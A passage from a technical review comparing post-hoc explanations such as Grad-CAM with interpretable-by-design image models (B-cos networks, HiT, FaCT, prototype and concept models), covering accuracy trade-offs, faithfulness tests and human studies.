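An exact matrix for each image is not unique to B-cos networks. For a fixed image, each ReLU is simply on or off, and an ordinary network reduces to

$$f(x)=W(x)\,x+b(x)$$

where $b(x)$ collects the effects of the biases. Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, point out that this $W(x)$ is the network's gradient. Without biases, gradient times input would therefore be an exact sum of pixel contributions too. It would still usually look like speckle.

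Part of the reason is that linear weights have to cancel distractions as well as detect the pattern. Suppose the pattern is (1, 0), and every image also contains a background of (1, 1) with varying strength. A linear unit can measure the pattern alone only with weights proportional to (1, −1), which cancel the background. Someone looking at the weights would see a strong negative value at the second pixel, where the pattern is zero.

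Training pushes a B-cos unit's weights towards the pattern because the unit's output can never exceed the length of its input, and reaches that limit only when weights and input point the same way. With $B=2$, weights in the direction of (1, −1) would give the pattern an output of 0.5, while weights of (1, 0) would give 1. The training loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and favours a high logit for the correct class. Since the weights cannot grow longer, the network has to raise that logit by aligning the weights in every layer with patterns from the class. According to *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which extends the design to graphs, this alignment gives the matrix a meaning that the matrix of a ReLU network lacks.

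The argument about length is not quite complete, because later B-cos networks contain normalization layers, which rescale their inputs and so cancel any change in the length of the weights before them. Arya, Rao and colleagues left the weights at their original lengths and still got readable maps, so the cosine factor probably matters more than the unit length.

Training can also produce an exact map that is no use to a reader. In some of the 2023 networks, the edge of the image made a large positive contribution to every class, and the object then made negative contributions to the wrong classes. The edge in effect replaced the bias term that the designers had removed. The maps were accurate, but they highlighted the edge of every photograph. Böhle and colleagues solved the problem by changing the training target for wrong classes from 0 to one divided by the number of classes, so that training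 no longer rewarded pushing those logits far below zero.

### Accuracy and localization on ImageNet

The most accurate B-cos network in the 2023 paper was a ResNet-152 that reached 80.2% on ImageNet, 2.1 points below an ordinary ResNet-152 trained in a similar way.

Böhle and colleagues tested localization by arranging nine photographs of different classes in a 3-by-3 grid. For each class, they measured the share of the map's positive total that fell on that class's photograph. A uniform map would score 11%. The table compares each B-cos network's own map with Integrated Gradients, applied to the same network and its ordinary counterpart.

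| Network and length of training | B-cos accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Own map | Integrated Gradients, B-cos network | Integrated Gradients, ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 90 epochs | 75.9% | 76.1% | 90.2% | 57.5% | 26.9% |
| ResNet-152, 90 epochs | 76.6% | 78.3% | 91.3% | 57.7% | 27.4% |
| ResNet-152, 600 epochs | 80.2% | 82.3% | 85.3% | 41.1% | 29.8% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, 600 epochs | 77.5% | 82.5% | 69.6% | 31.9% | 23.1% |

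The loss of accuracy ranges from almost nothing to five points. ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, lost the most, possibly because its training recipe had been tuned for the ordinary version. When the researchers also removed the biases from the ordinary networks and trained for 90 epochs (passes through the training images), most of the B-cos networks were more accurate than the ordinary ones. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from removing the biases, which is necessary for the pixel contributions to add up to the whole output.

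The B-cos maps also scored higher than Grad-CAM and the other post-hoc methods in a closer comparison of two networks. Grad-CAM did well too, but its maps were much coarser. The score of Integrated Gradients roughly doubled when it was applied to a B-cos ResNet-50 instead of an ordinary one, so part of the improvement comes from the network rather than the explanation method.

The grid test has a clearer right answer than a test based on a box drawn around an object, because the evidence for "goldfish" should mostly lie in the photograph of the goldfish. But it does not check which part of that photograph mattered, and it used only images that the networks classified correctly and confidently.

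*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) provides more direct evidence about faithfulness. Its test deletes one part of an image at a time, using a method designed to keep the altered images familiar to the network. In a comparison of 23 explanation methods, models with built-in explanations scored far better than standard models, but the study also found a trade-off between this score and accuracy.

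### Transformers that add up patches

Self-attention already multiplies its input by a matrix that depends on the image, so it fits into the B-cos scheme with few changes. However, part of a B-cos transformer's logit comes from the position codes, so the pixel contributions do not add up to the full logit. Böhle and colleagues found no sign that this harmed the maps.

The smallest B-cos transformer reached 60.0% accuracy, compared with 70.3% for an ordinary one, while the base-sized version lost only 0.9 points. Putting four convolutional layers in front raised the base-sized model's accuracy from 74.4% to 77.1%, slightly above its ordinary counterpart. The added layers also raised its localization score from 74.6% to 86.5% on grids of four photographs, where a uniform map would score 25%.

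*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) takes an approach closer to BagNets. In each layer of its Hindered Transformer (HiT), the class token collects a weighted sum of the patch vectors and undergoes no further processing, so the logit is a sum over patches and layers. The patch vectors do not exchange information through attention, but the network averages neighbouring patches between some layers so that later vectors cover a wider area of the image.

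HiT was 75.0% accurate on ImageNet, against 81.1% for DeiT-B, an ordinary transformer of the same size, and 83.6% for a version with a better training recipe. Most of the lost accuracy seems to come from keeping the patches separate. Replacing the averaging in a small HiT with a learned filter that mixes neighbouring patches raised accuracy from 65.6% to 75.9%, but made the evidence harder to trace to a single patch.

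HiT's own maps had an insertion score of 0.57, compared with 0.49 for Grad-CAM and 0.40 for a version of attention rollout, all on the same trained HiT. Such rankings can depend on what replaces the missing pixels, as *Back to the Baseline* (2025) confirmed for more than 15 methods on ResNet-50. But HiT's maps still scored highest when Jeanneret and colleagues started from a blurred image instead of a blank one.

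### Converting a trained network

Training a B-cos network from scratch wastes the work that went into existing models. Arya, Rao and colleagues found that they could treat an ordinary network as a B-cos network with $B=1$ and biases, then convert it in three steps:

1. Adapt the first layer to six colour values. Each original weight becomes half its value for the colour and minus half for the colour's complement. The two halves add up to the old result, because the software subtracts the average colour first and this makes the complement the exact negative of the colour.
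2. Set $B=2$ everywhere and delete all the biases.
3. Fine-tune the network on its original task.

This conversion is called B-cosification. Changing $B$ and the biases gradually brought no clear benefit over changing them all at once. Deleting the biases greatly improved the maps. A ResNet-18 scored 21.4% on the grid test before conversion, 47.2% after fine-tuning with the biases kept, and 87.6% after fine-tuning without them. Accuracy was about the same with or without biases.

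The table gives accuracy on ImageNet. The last column shows how much sooner the converted network reached the accuracy of a B-cos network trained from scratch.

| Network | Original | B-cos from scratch | Converted | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.6% | 76.3% | 5.0 times |
| ViT-S | 74.4% | 69.2% | 75.2% | 9.0 times |
| ResNet-50, stronger starting weights | 80.9% | 75.9% | 77.3% | 9.0 times |
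| ViT-L with convolutional layers in front | 77.9% | 77.8% | 77.1% | none |

For DenseNet-121, the paper gives a speed-up of 4.7 times in one place and 5.0 in another. These figures leave out the original training, which is fair if someone else has already done it. The gains in accuracy are less surprising given that a converted network has been trained twice. The converted ResNet-50 with the stronger starting weights beat the B-cos network trained from scratch but was 3.6 points less accurate than the model it came from.

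Arya, Rao and colleagues also converted a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 backbone, training it to reproduce the original's image vectors with far less data than CLIP was trained on. The converted model could still classify images by comparing them with written class names. It was less accurate than the original but more accurate than an earlier model that connected a B-cos network to CLIP's vectors.

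At first, the maps for a prompt such as "a photo of a cow" spread widely over the image. They became much sharper when the researchers gave more weight to the parts of the last layer that best matched the prompt. The converted model does not use this reweighting to compute its image vector, so the sharper maps are exact explanations of a slightly different calculation.

### What an exact sum can leave out

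Researchers often describe B-cos explanations as faithful by design, which is true in the sense that the contributions add up to the logit and come from the weights the network applied. But removing a pixel may change the output by a different amount than that pixel's contribution, even though many users interpret the contribution that way.

A single B-cos unit with weights (1, 0) and $B=2$ shows the difference. For the image (0.6, 0.8) again, the cosine is 0.6 and the output is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The first pixel contributes all 0.36, and the second contributes nothing because its weight is zero. But the second pixel's presence lowers the output by 0.24. If it is set to zero, the image points exactly along the weights, so the cosine becomes 1 and the output rises to 0.6.

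The map misses this because it treats the cosine as fixed, although the cosine depends on every pixel. Integrated Gradients, starting from zero, divides the same output into 0.59 for the first pixel and −0.23 for the second. These values also add up to 0.36, so different sets of contributions can sum exactly to the same output. In this example, Integrated Gradients better indicates what would happen if the second pixel were removed, but B-cos maps locate evidence much better in the grid test.

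HiT has a milder version of the problem. Its attention weights for all patches in a layer must add up to 1, so removing one patch changes the weights of the others. Of the designs described here, only BagNets rule out such interactions, and only between parts of the image that never appear in the same patch. Testing whether a B-cos network relies on a hospital tag therefore still requires editing the image.

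Like other heatmaps, the sum also does not show which property of a pixel mattered, as Jeanneret and colleagues acknowledge for HiT. B-cos maps are slightly more informative because the rows of $W(x)$ can be drawn in colour, and the result often resembles the object. However, a yellow, bus-shaped picture does not show whether the network would recognize a blue bus.

### FaCT

In *FaCT*, released in October 2025, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues tried to fill this gap by putting a sparse autoencoder inside a trained B-cos network. Researchers usually use sparse autoencoders to analyse a model from outside. In FaCT, the later layers receive only the activations that the autoencoder reconstructs, so everything they use has to pass through its dictionary entries, which the paper calls concepts.

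Each dictionary has 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, and only 8, 16 or 32 can be active at any one position. The encoder has no biases, so both halves of the network still reduce to exact sums:

$$S_c=\sum_k(\text{contribution of concept }k),\qquad u_k=\sum_{\text{pixels}}(\text{contribution to concept }k)$$

Here $u_k$ is the total activation of concept $k$. For a photograph of a school bus, a user can see that a "yellow" concept supplied 4.3% of the logit and which pixels activated it. Classes share concepts, which can help explain mistakes. When the network misclassified a basketball picture as volleyball, concepts for a ball, jerseys and bare limbs contributed to both logits.

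Adding the dictionary lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than three points. To check the contributions, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted concepts in order of importance. The logit and the accuracy fell faster when they ranked the concepts by FaCT's contributions than by gradients or other common estimates. This is better evidence than the exact sum alone, because it tests what happens when concepts are removed.

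In the same test, deleting a few concepts at one of the earlier layers made accuracy collapse, because a small group of concepts contributed to every decision. FaCT's ranking still beat the others when the researchers kept that group from being deleted. But a concept that supports every class explains little about any one prediction, much like the image edges in the earlier B-cos networks.

In a study with 38 volunteers, people found FaCT's concepts much easier to interpret than the channels of an ordinary B-cos network. Pixel maps raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point on a five-point scale. The paper shows this effect for concepts that had rated poorly without maps, so some of the rise may be due to chance, because concepts that scored low by chance would tend to score higher with any second group of volunteers.

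As with any sparse autoencoder, the concepts come without names. An automatic labelling method called one of the basketball concepts "jerseys", which seems right, but it called the concept for limbs "flexible". The names don't affect how exact the calculation is.

### B-cos maps on chest X-rays

Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks*, converted several networks and trained them on two sets of X-rays with boxes around the abnormalities, one for pneumonia and one covering 14 findings. On the pneumonia set, a B-cos ConvNeXt-base detected 79.9% of cases, compared with 44.8% for the ordinary network. It also raised more false alarms, so its overall accuracy was slightly lower, at 79.4% compared with 81.0%.

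A grid pattern covered the first maps. Convolutional networks shrink their feature maps by skipping positions, which can turn fine detail into a false regular pattern. The grid was present in the network's calculation, so an exact map had to show it, but a radiologist could hardly use such a map. Blurring the feature maps before skipping positions removed the grid.

The study measured localization in two ways. The first is the share of the map's positive total that falls inside a box. For the second, the researchers rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1, kept the pixels above 0.5, and divided the area these pixels shared with the boxes by the total area covered by either. The table shows the results for pneumonia.

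| Network | Map | Share inside the box | Overlap with the boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-base, ordinary | Grad-CAM | 15.3% | 18.7% |
| ConvNeXt-base, B-cos | Grad-CAM | 16.4% | 15.9% |
| ConvNeXt-base, B-cos | Own map | 18.6% | 1.4% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | Grad-CAM | 16.3% | 4.4% |
| ResNet-50, B-cos | Grad-CAM | 17.6% | 17.3% |
| ResNet-50, B-cos | Own map | 24.1% | 4.7% |
| ResNet-50, B-cos with blurring | Own map | 20.1% | 10.6% |

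The B-cos maps put more of their total inside the boxes than Grad-CAM did, yet on the ConvNeXt network they overlapped with the boxes far less, probably because of the cut-off at 0.5. A B-cos map has a value for every pixel, and a few pixels are usually much stronger than the rest. Suppose a box contains 100 pixels, and a fine map gives one of them a value of 1 and fifty others a value of 0.3. The whole map lies inside the box, but only one pixel is above the cut-off, so the overlap is 1%. A smooth Grad-CAM map might keep 100 pixels, 40 of them inside the box. The box and the map together cover 160 pixels, so the overlap is 40/160, or 25%, even though 60 of the map's 100 pixels are outside the box.

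Other results in the study fit this explanation. Gradient times input, which also gives a value for every pixel, had an overlap of no more than 1.4% on any network. Blurring inside the B-cos ResNet-50 more than doubled the overlap of its maps, even though the share inside the box fell.

B-cos also has no clear advantage on the other measure. On the 14 findings, Grad-CAM on an ordinary ConvNeXt-tiny put 14.9% of its map inside the boxes, compared with 12.3% for the B-cos network's own map. On ResNet-50, the two approaches tied at 9.4%. For pneumonia, gradient times input applied to the B-cos ConvNeXt scored 21.9%, compared with 18.6% for the network's own map. The paper's conclusion that the built-in maps outperform Grad-CAM therefore holds only for some networks and measures. Keeping the same number of pixels from every map would make the overlap scores fairer.

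## Comparing the two approaches on accuracy, cost and range of use

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known argument for designing models to be interpretable, which is that nobody should use black-box models with post-hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions. The argument has three premises: a post-hoc explanation cannot match the model everywhere, people who make high-stakes decisions need one that does, and interpretable models can be just as accurate. Most of Rudin's examples use data whose inputs already have meanings, such as a person's age or number of arrests. Pixels have no such meanings, so each premise needs a separate check for images.

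### Whether a post-hoc explanation can match the model

Rudin treats an explanation as a second model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, the original would be unnecessary, so any explanation needed alongside it must sometimes be wrong. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user cannot tell when. Even an explanation that always agrees with the model may use different features. For example, a model that predicts rearrest from only age and criminal record may agree closely with an imitation that uses race, because race is correlated with both.

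This describes LIME well, since LIME fits a simple second model, but it describes Grad-CAM less well, because Grad-CAM uses the network's own activations and gradients. Rudin also objects that saliency maps show where the evidence is but not how the model uses it. In one example, a photograph of a husky produces essentially the same map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". The objection is fair, but it also applies to a BagNet's exact map.

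*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to a chosen set of changes to the input. The explanation's scores must predict the effects of those changes within some tolerance, and the model's training must have covered inputs changed in that way. By this standard, a map could be faithful about removing a hospital tag and unfaithful about everything else. The paper applies this definition to post-hoc methods and finds that every failure it lists breaks at least one condition. But exact explanations can break them too. In the single B-cos unit described earlier, removing a pixel with zero contribution still changed the output.

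### Whether high-stakes decisions need a complete explanation

Rudin gives practical reasons for wanting to see the whole calculation. If a judge knows that a crime was much worse than the formal charge suggests, a transparent risk score lets the judge check whether this is already taken into account, whereas a black box leaves the judge guessing how much to adjust the score. The developer of a black box with a separate explanation also has two models to troubleshoot instead of one.

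Many questions about image classifiers are narrower. A developer can find out whether a network uses a hospital tag by painting over the tag and running the network again, without understanding the rest of the calculation. Rudin partly concedes this in discussing the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, where she argues that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have exposed the problem.

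Showing the complete calculation also helps only if people can follow it. ProtoPNet's explanation for one bird species has ten prototypes, each with a source image, a heatmap, a similarity score and a weight. A radiologist with two minutes per scan may learn less from an explanation this detailed than from one well-tested heatmap.

### Whether interpretable models can be as accurate

Rudin gives strong evidence that interpretable models can be about as accurate as black-box models when the data has meaningful features. A list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicts rearrest in Broward County, Florida, about as well as COMPAS, a commercial score with more than 130 inputs. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results and then correcting the data helped much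 more than changing the algorithm.

Rudin also offers a theoretical reason to expect accurate interpretable models. Finite data usually allow many models with almost equal accuracy, a set Rudin calls the Rashomon set. If this set is large and varied, it probably contains a model that people can understand. The argument does not show how to find that model, and Rudin acknowledges that training under interpretability constraints can be computationally hard and require expert time. For images, the evidence comes from early prototype networks, which Rudin describes as approximately as accurate as the networks they came from.

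Selvaraju and colleagues had a simpler answer to the accuracy problem: Grad-CAM explains a network without changing it, so it does not reduce its accuracy. This is an advantage, but it does not show whether the explanation is good. Grad-CAM can also help improve the data, as interpretable models can. Selvaraju and colleagues used its maps to find and correct the gender imbalance in their photographs of doctors and nurses.

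Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would require organizations to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This is easier to defend for images, but it would work only if the comparison were fair.

### How to compare accuracy fairly

Both models should start from the same backbone and pretrained weights, use the same images, and train for the same length of time. Each should also be tuned separately, because a training recipe that suits one may hurt the other. An unsuitable recipe may explain the poor results of the B-cos ConvNeXt and of the ordinary ResNet-50 in the OPAL study.

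Both models should also receive the same extra information. If a concept bottleneck model learns from 112 attributes per bird, the ordinary network should learn to predict them too, as an additional output that its class prediction doesn't have to use. Otherwise, the benefit of the extra labels may hide a loss of accuracy from the bottleneck. A converted network that has been trained twice should be compared with an ordinary network given the same additional training.

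Small differences also need enough test images. At 80% accuracy on 500 images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{500}}\approx 0.018$$

or 1.8 percentage points, so a two-point gap could easily be chance. With 50,000 images it is about 0.2 points, but repeated training runs may still differ by more than that.

The table lists the accuracy results from the earlier sections. Each change is in percentage points, relative to the ordinary network in the same study unless otherwise noted.

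| Method | Test | Change in accuracy | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Any trained network it can explain | 0 | One backward pass per map |
| CAM | ImageNet, VGG and GoogLeNet | −2.2 and −3.1 | Retraining a rebuilt network |
| CGC | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | −1.5 | About 40% longer training |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | −10.4 | An attack on every training image |
| Joint concept bottleneck | CUB birds | −2.4 | 112 attribute labels |
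| Label-free concept bottleneck | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | −4.2 | A concept list and CLIP |
| ProtoPNet | CUB birds, several backbones | −3.5 to +2.9 | Training in several stages |
| OPAL | ImageNet, ConvNeXt-Tiny | −0.6 | Retraining |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | ImageNet, five best guesses, against VGG-16 | −2.5 | Slower than ResNet-50 |
| B-cos, from scratch | ImageNet, ResNets and ConvNeXt-Tiny | −5.0 to −0.2 | Full training |
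| B-cos, converted | ImageNet, four networks | −3.6 to +1.9 | Fine-tuning |
| Hindered Transformer | ImageNet, against DeiT-B | −6.1 | Full training |

These figures cannot be used to rank the methods, because the tests and comparison networks differ. The loss in accuracy from designing a network to be interpretable varies, and is sometimes close to zero. But a loss of a few percentage points can matter. The label-free bottleneck's 4.2-point loss raises the error rate from about 24% to 28%, which means about a sixth more mistakes.

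### The Standard Interpretable Model

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim than Rudin does, calling the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability "an artefact of model design". The paper calls a model interpretable for a particular user if its concepts mean what the user thinks they mean, its output depends only on those concepts, and it combines them in a way the user can follow.

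Their own analysis shows why these conditions can cost accuracy. If $Z$ is the model's input, $C$ its concepts, $\hat Y$ its prediction and $Y$ the right answer, then

$$I(Y;\hat Y)\le I(Y;C)\le I(Y;Z)$$

where $I$ is mutual information. The concepts come from the input, so they cannot contain more information about the answer than the input does. If they leave out something useful, no model restricted to those concepts can recover it.

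Barbiero and colleagues recover it by adding a second component, called the residual. In the simplest version, the output is

$$f(z)=F(c(z))+r(z)$$

where $F$ uses only the concepts and $r$ can use anything in the input. The interpretable part $F$ trains on its own loss, and no gradient from the residual reaches it. Switching off $r$ therefore leaves exactly the model that $F$ would have become alone. Correcting a concept also changes the whole model's logit by as much as it changes $F$, because $r$ does not depend on the correction.

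The mathematics shows only that an accurate model can contain an interpretable one without damaging it. The extra accuracy still comes from a part that nobody can read. Suppose the interpretable part, $F$, gives "malignant" a logit of −1 and the unreadable part, $r$, adds 3. The model's output is 2, which favors "malignant", but a doctor who reads the concepts sees evidence against it. The unreadable part could also hide a shortcut, as in the hybrid bird classifier of Espinosa Zarlenga, a co-author of the theory.

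The accuracy experiments used small language models trained on simple stories, with 623 concepts and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. The measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. A model that used only concepts had a perplexity more than ten times that of the ordinary model. Adding a residual closed most of the gap, though the abstract describes the result as matching the ordinary model. When Barbiero and colleagues switched the residual off, perplexity rose to about the level of the concept-only model, so the part people could read still predicted much less accurately than the whole model. None of these tests involved image classification.

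### What each approach can be used on

Gradient-based saliency methods work on almost any differentiable model and output, if the user has access to the weights. Perturbation methods such as RISE work without that access. Both kinds of method require extra computation for each explanation. In the runtime comparison in *DeepFaith* (2025), Integrated Gradients took about 10 times as long as Grad-CAM for a ResNet on ImageNet, and occlusion about 18 times as long. The paper's own method trains a separate network to produce explanations. Once trained, that network took less than a quarter of Grad-CAM's time.

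Models designed to be interpretable take more work up front because they need labels, new losses or retraining, and each new kind of model needs its own version of the design. B-cos networks have been extended to more kinds of model than most such designs. Researchers have converted pretrained language models into B-cos models and fine-tuned them, with performance close to that of ordinary fine-tuning.

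*B-cos GNNs* reports mixed accuracy on graphs, such as molecules represented as atoms and bonds. The paper uses the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its detections that are correct. On one chemistry dataset, the score fell from 0.80 with an ordinary network to 0.72 with a B-cos network, and on another it fell from 0.79 to 0.73. On digits converted into graphs, it rose from 0.86 to 0.93, but that gain is uncertain because a second table in the paper lists the ordinary network's score as about 0.90.

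On the digit graphs, the B-cos network's highest-ranked nodes had an overlap of 0.91 with the correct ones, compared with 0.63 for Integrated Gradients on an ordinary network. Each B-cos explanation took about 1 millisecond instead of 78. The overlap measures agreement with a known answer, so it does not test faithfulness directly. The design works only for graph networks that combine neighbouring nodes by adding them up.

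Image generation has been harder. In *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025), Bernold, Vandenhirtz and colleagues modified Stable Diffusion, which turns random noise into a picture that fits a written prompt. They trained it on 100,000 small images of bananas, cats, goats, flamingos and penguins. The network's explanation shows how much each word of the prompt contributed. "Flamingo" averaged 27.8% of the total, while "a" averaged 3.0%. When the model failed to draw a shark, the word "shark" had contributed only 0.18%.

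Bernold and colleagues acknowledge that the B-cos design makes the images worse. The version that predicted the noise in an image produced better pictures than the versions that predicted the clean image directly, but its explanation captured much less of the calculation. A large contribution from a word also does not show that the model understood it. Bernold and colleagues suggest that one model may have linked "flamingo" with purple, which would explain a purple cloud in the corner of a picture.

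### Large vision-language models

Large vision-language models take both images and text, and many can answer questions about a picture. In 2016, Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to a network that answered such questions, and the same calculation can start from the score of any word a newer model generates. The resulting map may not be faithful, however. The benchmark by Kowsar and colleagues, for example, goes no further than CLIP's image encoder, so it doesn't test maps for generated words.

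Models designed to be interpretable mostly use vision-language models as components. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (Nguyen, Ding and Vidal, 2026) describes a method that takes the vector a model such as CLIP produces for an image and expresses it as a combination of a few concept vectors along a path such as animal, mammal, cat. The method avoids the cost of labelling concepts in every image, and it recovered concepts better than earlier methods of this kind, with competitive accuracy. But the explanation starts from the image vector, so it does not show how CLIP computed that vector from the pixels.

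The concepts may also be unreliable. Barbiero and colleagues made copies of a handwritten digit in increasingly strong red, then tested whether CLIP, Moondream2 and Qwen2 could put them in order. All three made many mistakes, and Moondream2's and Qwen2's answers sometimes depended on which image came first. Moondream2's image encoder did contain the information needed, because matching each image to a set of ordered examples recovered the order perfectly. The test covered only one concept on one digit, but it is a reason for caution when using such models to label concepts automatically.

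The largest concept-based model that Barbiero and colleagues identify, Steerling-8B, handles only language. It has about 33,000 concepts with human-readable labels and another 101,000 without. Among the labelled concepts, its next-token predictions depended almost entirely on about 500, which is still too many for a person to check. Limiting the model to 16 made its predictions worse.

### HIVE: the same tasks for four kinds of explanation

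*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) used the same tasks to compare Grad-CAM with three models designed to be interpretable. It reports 19 studies with 50 online participants each. Most used bird photographs without species names so that participants could not rely on what they already knew.

In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible species and tried to pick the correct one, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The last column covers only images the model classified correctly.

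| Explanation | Right predictions judged right | Wrong predictions judged right | Correct species picked from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

With every method, participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions. Which method looks best depends on the task. Grad-CAM was clearly the most useful for picking among four species, but it barely helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones, with a gap of 5 points compared with about 20 for ProtoPNet. The order changed again on ImageNet photographs, with gaps of 16 points for Grad-CAM and 2 for BagNet. When the network was wrong about a bird, people using Grad-CAM picked the correct species only 26.4% of the time.

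BagNet's result shows that an exact explanation can still be hard to use. A BagNet predicts the class whose map has the highest total, so participants only had to find the map with the most red to identify the network's prediction. They did so for 50.4% of the birds the network had classified correctly.

ProtoTree, a prototype model, gave similarity scores that had a correlation of only 0.06 with people's ratings of how similar the image parts were.

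*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE is unfair to prototype models. HIVE asks for detailed ratings of vague qualities, sorts prototypes by class and hides their activation values, so participants do not follow the model's actual process, which is the main reason to use such a model. But Kim and colleagues simplified the explanations because ProtoTree's full set of decisions had overwhelmed people in pilot studies. If the complete explanation is too complicated to test, it is probably too complicated for many users as well.

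Participants still wanted explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2 points more accurate in a low-risk setting and 10.9 points more accurate in a high-risk one. Most of the accuracy losses in the table above are smaller than these margins. However, the explanations had often failed to help the people who expressed these preferences.

### FunnyBirds: removing parts from artificial birds

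Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, tested faithfulness with computer-drawn birds. Each of the 50 species has its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail, and software can remove any of these parts cleanly. The researchers also removed random parts from half of the training images. This avoids the main weakness of most deletion tests, which is that the altered images are unlike those the network was trained on.

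Hesse and colleagues converted every explanation into a score for each part and measured three things:

- Completeness is high if the explanation highlights the parts the prediction needs and leaves out those it does not.
- Correctness is high if the parts with the highest scores are the ones whose removal lowers the logit most. A value of 0.5 means no relation.
- Contrastivity is high if explanations for two different species highlight the parts that belong to each. Guessing would give 0.5.

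The table shows seven of the 24 combinations of network and explanation.

| Explanation | Network | Accuracy | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own map | BagNet | 100% | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| Own map | B-cos ResNet-50 | 96% | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Prototypes | ProtoPNet, ResNet-50 | 94% | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Integrated Gradients | ResNet-50 | 100% | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
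| Grad-CAM | ResNet-50 | 100% | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Grad-CAM | VGG-16 | 99% | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Relevance propagation | Vision transformer | 98% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 |

BagNet had the best average, but Grad-CAM on VGG-16 and relevance propagation on a transformer were close behind, and both beat the B-cos network. The choice of network mattered as much as the choice between the two approaches. The high contrastivity scores also weaken Rudin's claim that saliency maps tend to look alike for every class. Some methods do produce such maps, but Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50 nearly always highlighted the right parts for each species.

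ProtoPNet did worst, with a correctness of 0.24. This corresponds to an average rank correlation of about −0.5, so the parts it scored highest tended to matter least. Of 1,000 image patches that it matched with prototypes, only 510 shared a bird part with the prototype, and 26.3% touched none of the five removable parts. The boxes may explain some of this, because they are known to misplace a prototype's evidence. Hesse and colleagues advise caution in comparing different types of explanation, because each type must be converted into part scores differently.

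Cartoon birds also suit BagNets unusually well, because one small patch can show a whole beak and the species doesn't depend on how the parts are arranged. But built-in explanations also did better on real images in the 2024 benchmark of attribution quality.

### Choosing between them

Recent position papers disagree about where the field should put its effort. Swamy, Frej and Käser (2025), in *The Future of Human-Centric Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Is Not Post-Hoc Explanations*, side with Rudin against post-hoc explanation. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models*, still see a role for existing explanation tools, which they consider mature enough to compare what different models have learned. They also want researchers to measure how well people can understand each model, using independent evaluators because experts may only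 confirm what they already expect. HIVE and FunnyBirds support this position, because in both, some models designed to be interpretable did worse than Grad-CAM.

A post-hoc method is the only option for someone who has to audit a model already in use, because a new interpretable model would not explain the old one. It is also the better choice when the question is narrow enough to check by editing images, or when no one can retrain the model. If the evidence is spread over a whole image, as with the texture of a diseased organ, prototypes and small patches are unlikely to help, and a saliency map followed by tests on altered images is a reasonable approach.

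Training a model to be interpretable makes more sense before deployment, when the developer controls the training and many people will use the explanations repeatedly. If experts already describe the task with a short list of findings and can label them, a concept bottleneck lets them correct the model in their own terms. Prototypes suit classes that differ in small local details, and they let a developer look for unexpected shortcuts before the model classifies anything. If a developer mainly wants detailed maps and already has a good network, converting it to B-cos takes less compute than training a new one.

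If the interpretable model is less accurate, its explanations have to make up the difference. Suppose an ordinary network makes 20 mistakes per 1,000 scans and an interpretable one makes 25. The interpretable one is safer only if its explanations help doctors catch at least six more mistakes than they would with the ordinary one, after subtracting any correct answers the explanations lead them to reject. A hospital can measure this by giving doctors the same scans with each model and counting the final errors.
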